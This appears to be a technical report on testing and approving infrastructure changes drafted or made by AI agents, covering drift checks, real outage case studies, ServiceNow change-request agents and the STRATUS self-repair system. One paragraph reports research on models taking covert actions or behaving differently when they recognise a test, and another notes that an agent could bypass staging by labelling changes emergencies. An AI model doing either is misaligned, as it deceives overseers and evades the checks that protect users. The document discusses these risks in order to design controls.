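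The test cases were also tidier than real drift. Yang and colleagues had a language model write changed Terraform files, mostly based on Amazon's instructions for routine maintenance, and applied those files to create the drift. An engineer making changes by hand in a console might leave a messier log.

### Looking for drift with tools that may be wrong

A nightly plan does not cover resources that Terraform doesn't manage, or faults that the cloud provider reports as successes. An agent can look for these with other tools, but those tools can be wrong too. Abuzakuk and colleagues describe a tool that looks up a server's address in a fixed list, then checks whether the server responds. If the network later gives that address to a different machine, the tool contacts that machine instead and reports that the server is healthy.

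The RIVA system requires at least two different checks before it draws a conclusion. One agent reads the specification and picks a property to verify, such as "port 8443 is closed". Another agent chooses a way to check it, runs the check and records the result in a shared history. The first agent then asks for a different check of the same property. For the port, one check could read the firewall's rules from the cloud provider, and the other could try to connect from outside.

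Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA with the model gpt-oss-120b on AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which agents detect, locate and explain faults in a simulated cloud service. To imitate a faulty tool, they made the tool for reading logs or the one for reading performance measurements return nothing, without an error message. The table shows average success rates:

| Agent | All tools working | Log tool faulty | Measurement tool faulty |
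|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RIVA with two checks raised the average success rate across the two faulty tools from 27.3% to 50.0%. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the improvement seen with working tools to dividing the job between two agents. The second check is a more likely cause, because in their results RIVA with two agents and one check did no better than the single agent.

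RIVA never finished a task when it was required to run three checks, because it must complete all three before reaching a conclusion and the benchmark didn't offer three different ways to verify the same property. A practical version would need a way to report that two checks agree and no third is available.

RIVA with two checks scored higher when a tool was faulty than when all the tools worked, which suggests that the averages are very noisy. The benchmark also tests whether agents can diagnose incidents, not whether they can compare a live system with its Terraform files, so RIVA's accuracy at finding drift is still unknown. An agent that is wrong about half the time should not correct drift by itself. It could still report in a proposal that port 8443 is open and attach the firewall's rules and the result of the connection attempt. An engineer can then decide whether to close the port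 or add it to the baseline.

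## Why a change that passes in the sandbox can fail in production

An agent's change can match the baseline and pass every test and a careful review, yet still take the production system offline. The tests only show how the change behaves in the sandbox, which usually has less data, fewer users and different settings from production.

Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, analysed 30 incidents, half from interviews with eight engineers and half from published reports. Nearly all were at least partly failures of testing. They found that test environments often can't match production's traffic, don't run long enough for a slow problem to appear, and don't always reach the error states that occur in production. Growth beyond some limit triggered eleven of the incidents, new code or settings ten, faults in hardware or system software six, and infrastructure changes three. Engineers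 tend to recall dramatic incidents and companies tend to publish them, so these counts don't show how common each cause is.

Later collections are larger. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gathers 950 public incident reports from Atlassian, Google, GitHub and Microsoft Azure, with causes that include configuration errors, exhausted resources and failures that spread between services. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) sorts 772 configuration errors by root cause: a value breaks a rule, a resource is unavailable, two components are incompatible, or somebody misunderstands what a setting means. A sandbox can catch a value that is invalid in every environment. It can easily miss an unavailable resource or an incompatibility between components, because its resources and components may differ from production's.

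### Data volume and content

Suppose the shop records every stock movement in a table of 400 million rows, and the ID column is about to run out of numbers. The agent proposes widening the column, which makes the database rewrite the whole table. In a sandbox with a sample of 10,000 rows, the rewrite takes 0.05 seconds, or 200,000 rows a second. At that rate, production needs 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes. The database blocks writes to the table during the rewrite, and every order writes a stock movement, so customers can't buy anything for about half an hour. These numbers are invented, but this kind of failure is familiar.

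*Incident Report* (Ray Chen, 2025) describes a case at Railway, the hosting company from the PocketOS deletion. On 28 October 2025, a routine change added a column with an index to a table of about a billion records. The database, PostgreSQL, can build an index while other programs keep using the table, but only if the command includes the word CONCURRENTLY, and this one didn't. On a small table, the command would have finished before anyone noticed, but this table stayed locked for about 30 minutes. Railway's servers kept opening connections that got stuck behind the lock, until no connections were left, including the ones for administrators. Staff knew what was wrong but couldn't connect to the database to stop it.

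Multiplying a change's test time by the increase in data can also underestimate how long it will take in production. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, loaded login records into a database that stores machines and the connections between them. Their first method loaded 100,000 connections in 38 seconds but needed 941 seconds for a million, about 25 times as long for ten times the data. With 24 million, it reached a six-hour limit. A few busy servers appeared in a large share of the logins, so the parallel loading programs kept waiting for one another to release those servers' records. Loading all the machines first and the connections afterwards cut the time for 24 million to 852 seconds.

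The shop should therefore time a change on a full-size copy, which copy-on-write can create without duplicating all the data up front. Similarly, the *migration style guide* of GitLab, a code-hosting company, tells developers to time database changes against GitLab.com, the company's live site, and recommends a limit of three minutes for ordinary ones.

A full-size copy of production contains only data that existed when the copy was made. On 29 May 2025, Google added code to the service that checks whether customers' requests are within their quotas. Two weeks later, a new policy with blank fields reached that code, which couldn't handle blanks and crashed. The policy had spread around the world within seconds, so the crash did too (Google's report, reposted by the booking-software company Ventrata, 2025). A perfect copy of the data from May would not have revealed the fault, because the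 policy that triggered it did not exist yet, but testing with blank, overlong and duplicate values might have.

### Load and concurrency

Railway had another database outage in December 2025, on a table of similar size. *Incident Report* (Dunnagan and Chen, 2025) explains that the change added a column that could be left empty. PostgreSQL can do this almost instantly without rewriting any rows, but it needs sole use of the table for a moment. A long-running query was still using the table, so the change waited, and other requests piled up until the connections ran out. Railway's servers then failed their health checks and stopped receiving traffic. Service recovered about eight minutes later, when the query finished and the change went through immediately.

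A full-size copy would not have caught this problem, because the change would have finished immediately with no other users on the copy. The shop could instead have the change give up after a few seconds and try again later. This can still go badly. GitLab's *2025-09-08* (2025) describes a database change that repeatedly timed out while waiting for a busy table, which held up other deployments until staff skipped it and planned a replacement with better retries. GitLab rated the incident as low severity, and a delayed release does much less harm than an outage.

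Load also varies over the day. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's cases, a company changed its database setup and saw no problems until the daily peak, when the database couldn't keep up. In another, new code wrote more log messages than before and filled the disks, but only after running for longer than the test had.

### Permissions, versions and settings

An agent often has full control of its sandbox, while the program that promotes its change to production has narrower permissions. If the change creates a table and then an index, but the promotion program is only allowed to create tables, production ends up with the table but not the index. A team can avoid this by running the final test under an identity with exactly the promotion program's permissions.

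Extra permissions can break things too. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare gave database users explicit access to some underlying tables that they could already use indirectly (Cloudflare, 2025). One program regularly queried for a list of columns without specifying which database, so after the change its results included the same columns again from the underlying tables. The program used the list to build a file for detecting automated visitors, and the duplicates pushed the file from its usual 60 or so entries past a limit of 200. The software that read the file crashed, and websites across Cloudflare's network showed error pages. A test of the permission change alone could have passed, because the permissions worked as intended.

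Settings differ between environments for good reasons, such as cost, but a cheaper setup may never run the faulty code. Sillito and Kutomi describe a fault in the code that reads stored objects back from a cache. That code ran in production, which used a cache spread over several machines, but never in the test environment, which kept its cache on the same machine. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code*, found that defects in configuration data were frequent in both 447 open-source repositories and 94 company projects. Some configuration values have to differ between a sandbox and production, so testing the sandbox's values does little to show whether production's are correct.

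Versions also change. A file can name a server image that the cloud provider has since withdrawn, and a syntax checker will accept the file because the name is correctly written. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) classifies errors in Terraform files written by models and uses the change logs of Terraform's provider plugins to explain errors that depend on when a file was written. Failed files had 2.46 errors on average, so fixing the first error often exposes the next.

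*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much syntax checks miss. Six models wrote configuration templates for 153 tasks on Amazon's cloud, and the researchers then deployed the results. Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed to deploy. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But many ready-made templates from Amazon's documentation and GitHub also failed. Of 465 with valid syntax that were considered for the tasks, only 200 remained after deployment tests. Common problems included missing values, outdated references and dependencies on resources defined elsewhere.

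Deploying a template to a test account is clearly better than checking its syntax, but a template that deploys there can still fail in production. Zhang and colleagues used a test account with Amazon's default quotas and no existing resources. A production account may have already reached a quota or contain a resource with the same name as one in the template.

### Simulated outside services

The sandbox can't charge real cards or book real couriers, so the shop simulates the payment and courier services. The simulated payment service may accept a card that the real one would reject, or return only "payment failed" where the real one returns a code meaning "try again in 30 seconds". An agent that has seen only the simulated message may write a program that gives up on payments it could have collected by retrying.

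*MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools with recordings of 14 real tools from Lark, a workplace application, using 25 successful and 25 failed interactions. Simulators written from the documentation alone returned generic errors instead of the server's own codes and formats. Simulators that also drew on observations of the real tools closely reproduced the real responses. The test shows that the simulators follow the same rules as the real tools, but it doesn't show that they would have the right data during an agent's task, because it first loads each simulator with the exact state the real service was in at the time.

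A language model can also simulate a tool by inventing its responses. In *Gecko* (2026), another model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It recognised 96.7% of successes and 87.5% of failures when the agents used the actual tools. When the tools were simulated, it recognised the same share of failures but only 91.3% of successes, so it rejected more good work without missing more bad work. This is encouraging, but the benchmark's "actual" tools are themselves small test programs, which are easier to imitate than a live payment service.

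Evidence of this kind is still scarce. *EnvSimBench* (2026) points out that two earlier systems for simulating agents' environments never defined how to measure a simulation's accuracy. Simulated users are a further problem for agents that talk to customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes how they differ from real users in tone, in how much information they give at once and in how they ask for clarification. A real customer might write only "wrong address again", while a simulated one might politely supply the order number.

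Agents can also behave better or worse when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues, however, found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it recognises that its actions have no consequences there. Staging limits this risk because the agent never acts on production. The risk returns if the shop gives an agent direct access because it behaved well in the sandbox.

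### Time since the test and the order of changes

A test result gets less reliable as production moves on, and so does a safety check. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business that began with an outdated check. One program regularly planned which network addresses customers should use to reach the database service DynamoDB, and three others, called Enactors, applied the plans independently. On the night of 19 October 2025, this happened:

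1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force and started to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was many versions out of date. That plan was now the live one, so all the service's addresses disappeared.

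The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand. The fault had been there all along, but only an unlikely combination of delays could trigger it. An agent's change can fail the same way if the promotion program checks the base version once at the start of a long series of writes instead of at each write.

The outage also involved one of the untested error states that Sillito and Kutomi describe. After DynamoDB came back, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had to reconnect to a very large number of them at once. The attempts timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. Amazon had no established procedure for this recovery and is now building tests for it.

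Changes that pass when tested together can also fail when they reach production one at a time. Suppose the agent proposes replacing the column "phone" with "mobile" and, separately, updating the checkout program to match. Checkout fails whichever change goes first, because the old program can't find "phone" once the column is replaced, and the new one can't find "mobile" until it is. The usual solution is to add the new column, release a program that can work with both, copy the data across, and delete the old column only when nothing uses it.

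That order also makes it safer to go back. Plushcap's summary, *Incident Report* (2025), attributes a Railway outage in September 2025 to a database change followed by an accidental return to older code. The shop should therefore test the new table with both the current program and the previous one, since someone may need to restore the previous one quickly. Old settings can also be restored by accident. In one incident that Sillito and Kutomi describe, someone deployed 12-month-old configurations, and several services that depended on them failed.

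### What a pass is worth

How much a passed test says about a change depends on three rates. Let p be the share of changes that are defective, d the share of defective changes that the tests catch, and f the share of sound changes that the tests wrongly reject. Then:

defective share of passed changes = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction counts the defective changes that pass, and the bottom counts all changes that pass. With the invented values p = 10%, d = 80% and f = 5%, 1,000 changes turn out as follows:

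| | Changes | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Sound | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

Of the 875 changes that pass, 20 are defective, or 2.3%.

Now suppose that 30% of defects show up only under production conditions, such as the daily peak. Then d cannot exceed 70%, however many tests the shop adds to the sandbox. At least 30 defective changes pass along with the 855 sound ones, so the defective share can't fall below 3.4%. Wrongly rejecting fewer sound changes hardly helps, since the share would still be 3.2% with f at zero. The shop has to bring production's conditions into the sandbox, make fewer defective changes, or catch the rest after promotion. If the agent improved enough to halve p to 5%, the share would fall from 3.4% to 1.6%.

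Retries, by contrast, can raise the share of defective changes among those that pass. Suppose the agent revises the 125 rejected changes from the table and resubmits them, and 50 are still defective. The same tests let through ten of those 50 and about 71 of the 75 sound ones, which raises the defective share of all passed changes from 2.3% to 3.1%. The record of a proposal should therefore include failed attempts, so that the reviewer knows how many tries it took to pass.

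If *Gecko*'s results held for the shop's changes, then by the formula, with p at 10%, 1.4% of passed changes would be defective when the judge saw actual tools and 1.5% when it saw simulated ones. But with simulated tools the judge would reject 78 of 900 sound changes instead of 30, and somebody would have to investigate each rejection.

A real set of tests may catch nearly every syntax error and none of the locking problems, so no single value of d describes it. The shop should record which kinds of fault the tests missed and estimate d separately for each kind.

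### Masked data and replayed traffic

A masked copy of production has the same number of rows, so it would reveal the 33-minute rewrite, but masking can hide other faults. If the shop replaces every customer's name with a tidy invented one, the copy loses the blank names, the apostrophes and the one name that is 70 characters long, which are the values most likely to break a program. Masking should therefore preserve blanks, lengths and duplicates. This can weaken privacy, because an unusual combination of values can identify a customer even without the name.

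To add load, the shop can record an hour of requests to production and send them to the sandbox at the same speed while the agent's change runs there. If a database change would have to wait behind a long query, the replay can reveal it, provided the recording includes that query. Replay has several limits:

- Once the change alters the system's behaviour, the recording no longer fits. If the replayed checkout gives an order a new number, later requests for the original number fail for no interesting reason.
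- Requests that would charge a card or send an email have to go to simulated services, with the inaccuracies those bring.
- The requests contain personal data and sometimes passwords, which the shop has to remove first.
- An ordinary Tuesday doesn't show how the change behaves in the week before Christmas. Sillito and Kutomi describe systems that passed their tests and failed later because usage had grown and the tests hadn't changed.

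Sending the requests at two or three times the recorded speed gives some idea of how much room is left.

### A simulated twin of the network

Some systems are too large to copy or depend too much on physical equipment. An organisation can't easily clone its office network, but it can build a simulation of how the machines connect, often called a digital twin, and test a change there.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues include a digital twin of the network in Sentinel-RL, a system that helps security staff respond to intruders. The twin is meant to test actions such as isolating a machine before anyone takes them on the real network. It copies the network's current layout and looks for knock-on failures, for example when the isolated machine is the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find one another. The result goes into the incident record, which would help a reviewer who can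 see that a command isolates one machine but may not know what depends on it.

However, Vallabhaneni and colleagues do not report any test of the twin. Their experiments measure how fast the system loads data, how quickly it raises alerts, how well it detects intruders and how long it takes to produce a recommendation. A recommendation takes a median of 6.33 seconds, and the breakdown of that time has no step for the twin. The trained part of the system chooses among only five actions, four that gather information and one that delivers a verdict, so the experiments included no isolation action for a twin to check.

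It is therefore unknown how often the twin would predict a failure correctly. A twin built from records of past connections probably leaves out anything the network hasn't used recently, such as a backup server that takes over only when the main one fails. An organisation could test its own twin with little extra work by having it predict the effects of planned maintenance, then comparing the predictions with what happens when staff switch the machines off.

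### Gradual release

The shop can also accept that some faults appear only in production and try to limit how many customers they reach. In a gradual release, or canary release, a change goes to a small share of users or servers first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Programmers often do this with a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for selected customers.

A small release needs enough traffic to reveal a fault. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and sends 5% of them, or 500, through the new code. If the fault breaks one order in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure on the first day is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, about 61%. After six days and 3,000 orders, it falls to about 5%. A release that moves from 5% to everyone after an hour would catch a crash but almost certainly miss this fault.

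Traffic also has to reach the new code for a gradual rollout to expose its faults. Google released its quota code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a new kind of policy could trigger it, according to Google's report (quoted in Willison, 2025). When the policy arrived, the code was already in every region. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the code had a "red-button" for turning it off but no feature flag. Google's report claims that a flag would have let staff catch the problem in staging, but that seems right only if someone had also tried a policy with blank fields while the flag was on.

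A gradual release has to limit the effects of a change as well as the change itself. Cloudflare's outage happened while the company was introducing new database permissions to one part of the database cluster at a time. The program that built the file ran every five minutes on whichever part was available, and each new file went to every machine in the network. A bad file therefore reached every machine even though few parts of the database had changed. Good and bad files alternated, so the network failed and recovered repeatedly, and staff at first suspected an attack.

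Some changes can't be released to a few users first. Every customer uses the same stock table, so the shop can't rewrite it for 5% of them. Configuration systems may not support gradual release either. One company in Sillito and Kutomi's study sent settings to its whole network within seconds, while it released code region by region over hours or days. An agent allowed to change settings but not code may therefore be able to cause an outage faster than it could with a code change.

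### Automatic checks and halts after promotion

After promotion, a program can watch measurements such as failed payments and response times, and stop or reverse the change if they get worse. Large companies detect such problems quickly but can still take a long time to stop them. The table gives the minutes from the start of each fault:

| Outage | Cause found | Main service restored |
|---|---|---|
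| Railway, October 2025 | 22 | 41 |
| AWS, October 2025 | 50 | 172 |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 129 | 182 |

An automated test at Cloudflare detected the errors after three minutes, and Railway's alarms went off after two. Most of the remaining time went to finding the cause or getting the system to respond. The promotion program can shorten the search by recording exactly when it applied each change, so that engineers can check the newest one first. It can also pause all further promotions as soon as an alarm goes off, before anyone knows the cause.

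The mechanism for stopping a change has to work while the system is failing. Railway's staff couldn't cancel the index because no database connection was free, and the company now plans to guarantee one for administrators. The shop should test this in the sandbox by using up every connection and then trying to stop a change.

Alarms can also be late or silent. Sillito and Kutomi's tables list 17 of the 30 incidents as detected late. With the faulty cache, error messages had appeared in the logs for hours before response times got bad enough to set off the alarm. In another case, wrong settings in the notification tool delayed the alert by four hours. It helps to set alarms for the specific harm a change could do, and the proposal's "expected effects" field is a good place to find it.

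An automatic response can make an outage worse. During the AWS outage, health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so working equipment alternately failed and passed. The automation kept removing that equipment from service, which left too little capacity for some customers, until engineers turned off automatic failover. AWS is now limiting how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic over several servers, can remove when health checks fail. The shop's automatic halt needs a similar limit. It could pause further promotions and turn off a feature flag by itself, but leave restoring an older database to a person, because that would also erase newer orders.

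## IT change requests drafted by agents

IT departments usually control changes to live services through change requests. A change request records what someone wants to change, why, when and how, and must go through a fixed series of approvals. Most of the request is prose, which a language model can write in seconds.

### How a change request works

ServiceNow's *Change Management Process Guide* (2022), a manual for the company's software for running IT departments, distinguishes three types of change:

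| Type | When it applies | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Low-risk, repeatable work with a history of success | The change management team approves a template once, and later uses need no approval |
| Normal | Changes that fit neither other type | The service owner, then the change advisory board |
| Emergency | A service has failed or is about to fail | The service owner alone |

The service owner is the person responsible for a service, such as the shop's checkout. A change advisory board, usually made up of people from several departments, checks the schedule for clashes and approves or rejects normal changes.

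A normal change begins as a draft record that only the requester looks at. The requester can't submit it until all 18 mandatory fields are filled in. Four of these hold plans: the implementation plan lists the steps, the communication plan covers who needs to be told, the test plan explains how to check the result, and the backout plan explains how to return to the earlier setup. After the service owner and the board approve the request, an implementer carries out the implementation plan at the planned start time and records what happened.

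In the review after a change, the implementer closes it as successful, successful with issues, or unsuccessful. Implementers therefore assess their own work, although a change manager can reopen the review if a fault appears later.

### What ServiceNow's agents write

ServiceNow's *Change request plans AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a change request's implementation, test and backout plans, justification, and risk and impact analysis. The agent reads the request, generates all the drafts and shows them to the user one at a time. The user can ask for revisions, and the agent saves each draft to the request once the user approves it.

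ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection Generate change request plans agentic workflow* (2025) describes an earlier version that used a separate agent for each document and based the plans on similar past requests. The agent that proposed a justification ran after the agents that wrote the plans. A model can find a plausible justification for almost any plan, so the person who wants the change should provide the justification and the agent should only word it.

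Three other agents help with the rest of the process:

- One assesses risk. According to ServiceNow's *Change risk and impact analysis AI agent* (2026), it looks for similar past changes and drafts its analysis from them. If it finds none, it asks whether to continue with general best practices, and stops if the user declines. Approvers should know which basis the analysis has, because general advice contains nothing about how the shop's own systems have behaved.
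- One checks for conflicts. ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection assess conflicts for a change request* (2026) explains that it summarises clashing changes, the affected systems, and maintenance or blackout periods (times when changes are forbidden). It needs the name of the system and the planned start and end times, and it can't find a clash with work that nobody has recorded.
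- One proposes templates for standard changes. In ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection create standard change template proposal* (2026), the agent lists similar past changes, the user picks one, and the agent turns it into a proposal for the change management team. This proposal needs the most careful review of all, because every later change made from an approved template skips the approval stage.

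None of these agents carries out the plans. The plan-drafting agent has three tools, which fetch the request, generate the text and save it to the request. If it writes "restart the standby server and confirm that it is receiving orders", the agent has not restarted a server, and nobody knows whether the step works. Likewise, a test plan only describes a test, and a backout plan may describe a rollback that isn't possible.

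A detailed backout plan in a change request used to be a sign that an engineer had thought about what could go wrong, but an agent can fill in every mandatory field without anyone having done so. The IT department should therefore require sandbox test results as well as written plans. It should also keep the user's approval of a draft separate from approval of the change, since the user has only agreed that the text may go into the record.

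### One request from start to finish

On Friday evenings, some of the shop's customers get an error when they try to pay. The order database runs on PostgreSQL and accepts 200 connections at once, three of them reserved for administrators. Each of the three web servers can open 60 connections, the warehouse program 20 and the reporting program 10. That makes 210 possible connections for 197 places. An engineer asks an agent to draft a request to raise the limit to 400. (The shop's figures are invented, but PostgreSQL's rules are real.)

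The agent's draft contains:

| Field | Draft |
|---|---|
| Base version | Configuration 31 of the order database, with a limit of 200 |
| Justification | The database refused 85 connections in the busiest hour last Friday |
| Implementation plan | Set the limit to 400, restart the database, then let each web server open 100 connections |
| Test plan | Place an order after the restart |
| Backout plan | Set the limit back to 200 and restart |
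| Risk | Low |

The configuration database lists four systems that depend on the order database: the web servers, the warehouse program, the reporting program and a standby. The draft doesn't mention the standby, a second server that copies every order and takes over if the main server fails.

The agent then follows its plan in a sandbox with full-size copies of the main server and the standby, while a program replays last Friday's busiest hour. When the main server restarts with the new limit, the standby stops copying orders, because PostgreSQL requires a standby's limit to be at least as high as the main server's. In production, customers could have kept ordering for days before anyone noticed that the standby was out of date.

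The agent changes the plan so that the standby's limit goes up first. Backing out requires the opposite order, so the agent changes the back-out plan too and tests both. This time the standby keeps up, and the database refuses no connections. Customers can't order during the restart, which takes 20 seconds.

Two more corrections follow. The conflict check shows that the network team will be replacing a firewall at the planned time, 03:00 on Tuesday, so the engineer moves the change to Wednesday. The service owner raises the risk from low to medium, because ServiceNow's guide reserves "low" for proven, repeatable changes and the shop has never made this one. The service owner and the board then approve this plan:

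1. Confirm that the configuration is still version 31 and that the standby is up to date.
2. Set the standby's limit to 400, restart it and wait for it to catch up.
3. Set the main server's limit to 400 and restart it.
4. Place a test order and cancel it.
5. Raise each web server's maximum from 60 to 100 connections, one server at a time.

The programs can now open at most 330 connections, which leaves 67 places free.

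Under the plan, the shop will also reverse the change during the first week if, for five minutes in a row, memory use exceeds 15 of the server's 16 GB, a typical query takes more than 30 milliseconds, or the standby is more than a minute behind. Staff would first return the web servers to 60 connections each, which reduces the load without restarting the database. They would then lower the limit itself at the next quiet hour, starting with the main server.

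On Wednesday at 03:00, the promotion program carries out the steps by running a script that the board approved along with the plan.

A successful restart at three in the morning says little about Friday evening, so the review stays open until the weekend:

| Busiest hour | Friday before | Sandbox | Friday after | Back out above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most connections at once | 197 | 290 | 264 | – |
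| Refused connections | 85 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Memory used | 11.0 GB | 13.1 GB | 12.7 GB | 15 GB |
| Typical query time | 12 ms | 14 ms | 15 ms | 30 ms |

The measurements stay below the thresholds and the standby keeps up, so the change remains in place. But 31 orders have no courier, because the courier's service accepts only 20 bookings a minute and the old limit had been holding orders back. The sandbox used a simulated courier without the booking limit, and the configuration database did not link the courier to the order database. The implementer closes the change as successful with issues, and the engineer opens a new request to put bookings in a queue.

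The closing notes should explain the courier problem in detail, because the risk agent may base its analysis on this request if someone later asks for a limit of 600. If the notes contained only "successful", the agent would have no reason to mention couriers. The template agent should not turn this request into a standard change yet, because the change has succeeded only once.

### The dispute over approval boards

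In this example, a test, a schedule check and the service owner found the mistakes before the board met, so the board added little. The same may often be true of real boards. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys software teams, has argued for years that these boards slow delivery without preventing failures.

Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes earlier evidence from the 2018 book *Accelerate* by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. In DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017, teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released changes less often and took longer to deliver them and to restore service. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did.

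DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* is based on answers from almost 1,000 people, 38% of them in the technology industry and 12% in financial services. They reported how often their teams released software, how long a change took to reach production, what share of changes harmed the service and how long recovery took. Redgate, which sells database software, quotes the report's finding that there was "no evidence" that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. DORA also found support for the idea that slow approval could do harm by leading teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier.

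These surveys can't show that boards cause the delays. Fragile, interconnected systems may both slow a company's delivery and lead it to set up a board. DORA's report attributes the weaker results of companies with more than 5,000 employees to both heavy approval processes and tightly coupled systems, in which a change to one part affects others. The failure rates are also respondents' rough estimates. Three of DORA's four performance groups had the same median answer, 0–15%, so a difference between 2% and 4% could easily go undetected.

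The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing technology change* uses records from 23 financial firms, covering more than a million changes made in 2019. The firms' change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

Neither figure proves that the boards were useless. Major changes are harder, and requesters may prepare them more carefully because a board will read them. The FCA suggests that many boards coordinate changes more than they check quality. It also found that firms with longer-established governance had fewer incidents, as did firms that released small changes often. These findings are also correlations, and they support controlled change in general more than boards.

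Later research by the analyst firm Forrester supports this. In *The New Change Management*, effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, but sending every change to a board did not correlate with better availability, better business results or fewer failures.

The strongest case for independent approval comes from regulation and tightly coupled systems. Financial rules often require segregation of duties, which means that nobody can approve a change they wrote. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* accepts this requirement but argues that a colleague on the same team can meet it by reviewing the change during development. DORA would keep boards for coordinating teams and making decisions that trade speed against business risk.

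A colleague on the same team may not know enough about a tightly coupled system, though. Someone who manages the shop's courier bookings might have warned that more orders would exceed the courier's limit, while another database engineer probably would not. The shop could ask the owners of the affected services to approve the change, without needing a board, as long as its records show which services those are.

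Agents make it harder to tell who wrote a change. If an engineer asks an agent to draft a change request and then approves it as the "second person", only one human has been involved. To keep duties segregated, the organization should treat the person who instructed the agent as the author and require approval from someone else. Agents can also draft far more requests than a change advisory board can read, which gives the organization more reason to reserve the board for risky changes.

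None of this research compares boards for agent-drafted changes. DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*) does cover AI. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarises its result as higher output but often lower stability. This result is a reason to keep some control over AI-assisted changes, but it does not show which control works best.

### Emergency repairs

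When a fault stops customers from paying, the shop needs a fix before the next weekly board meeting. ServiceNow's guide lets the service owner approve an emergency change alone, and if that takes too long, staff may make the change first and file the request afterwards. The guide recommends reviewing such changes to find out why approval couldn't wait.

Financial firms often use emergency changes. The FCA counted more than 33,000 in 2019, and at some firms they made up almost 20% of all changes. About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the average for all changes. The FCA cautions that the true rate could be higher, because staff may not have opened a second incident for a service that already had one.

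If an agent could file change requests after making the changes, it could skip staging by calling any change an emergency. The shop can instead test a few emergency repairs in the sandbox in advance and approve them for set conditions. One such repair could pause the warehouse and reporting programs when the order database runs out of connections. That frees 30 connections, leaving enough for the 180 the web servers need, without a restart. An agent could run this repair immediately and request the new connection limit through the normal change process.

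Prepared repairs don't help with a fault nobody expected. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system for this situation. It changes a live cloud service without human approval and undoes changes that make the service worse. Separate agents detect the failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo failed repairs. STRATUS measures the severity of a failure as:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

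The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Each repair attempt goes as follows:

1. STRATUS records the service's state and severity.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. No other STRATUS agent can change the service during this time.
3. STRATUS measures severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
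4. If severity has risen, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. The repair agent can then try another plan, up to a limit of nine retries.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 partway through and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. Another upgrade installs a faulty program and raises severity to 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state, where severity was 15.

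Chen and colleagues prove that severity is never higher after an attempted fix than when the agents first detected the failure. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nothing else changes the service in the meantime. To make undo possible, STRATUS blocks commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file instead of deleting it. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's own data or outside services.

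The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate states hidden because the other agents don't see them, but customers do. While the faulty upgrade was running, customers would have used a service twice as badly broken as before. The formula counts only problems that the monitoring detects, so a repair that corrupts orders undetected could pass as an improvement.

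Running on GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired nine of the 13 failures (69.2%) in AIOpsLab, the benchmark also used to test RIVA. The next-best agent repaired 46.2%. On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS repaired nine of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for ITBench's own agent. Much of the AIOpsLab result came from STRATUS's ability to undo a failed attempt before trying again. With a single attempt, it repaired two of the 13. When it could retry but not undo, it repaired three, because each new attempt began with the damage from the last.

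The ITBench result is less impressive than it looks. In eight problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing programs one by one, which cleared the benchmark's artificial faults. Chen and colleagues concede that restarts may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting.

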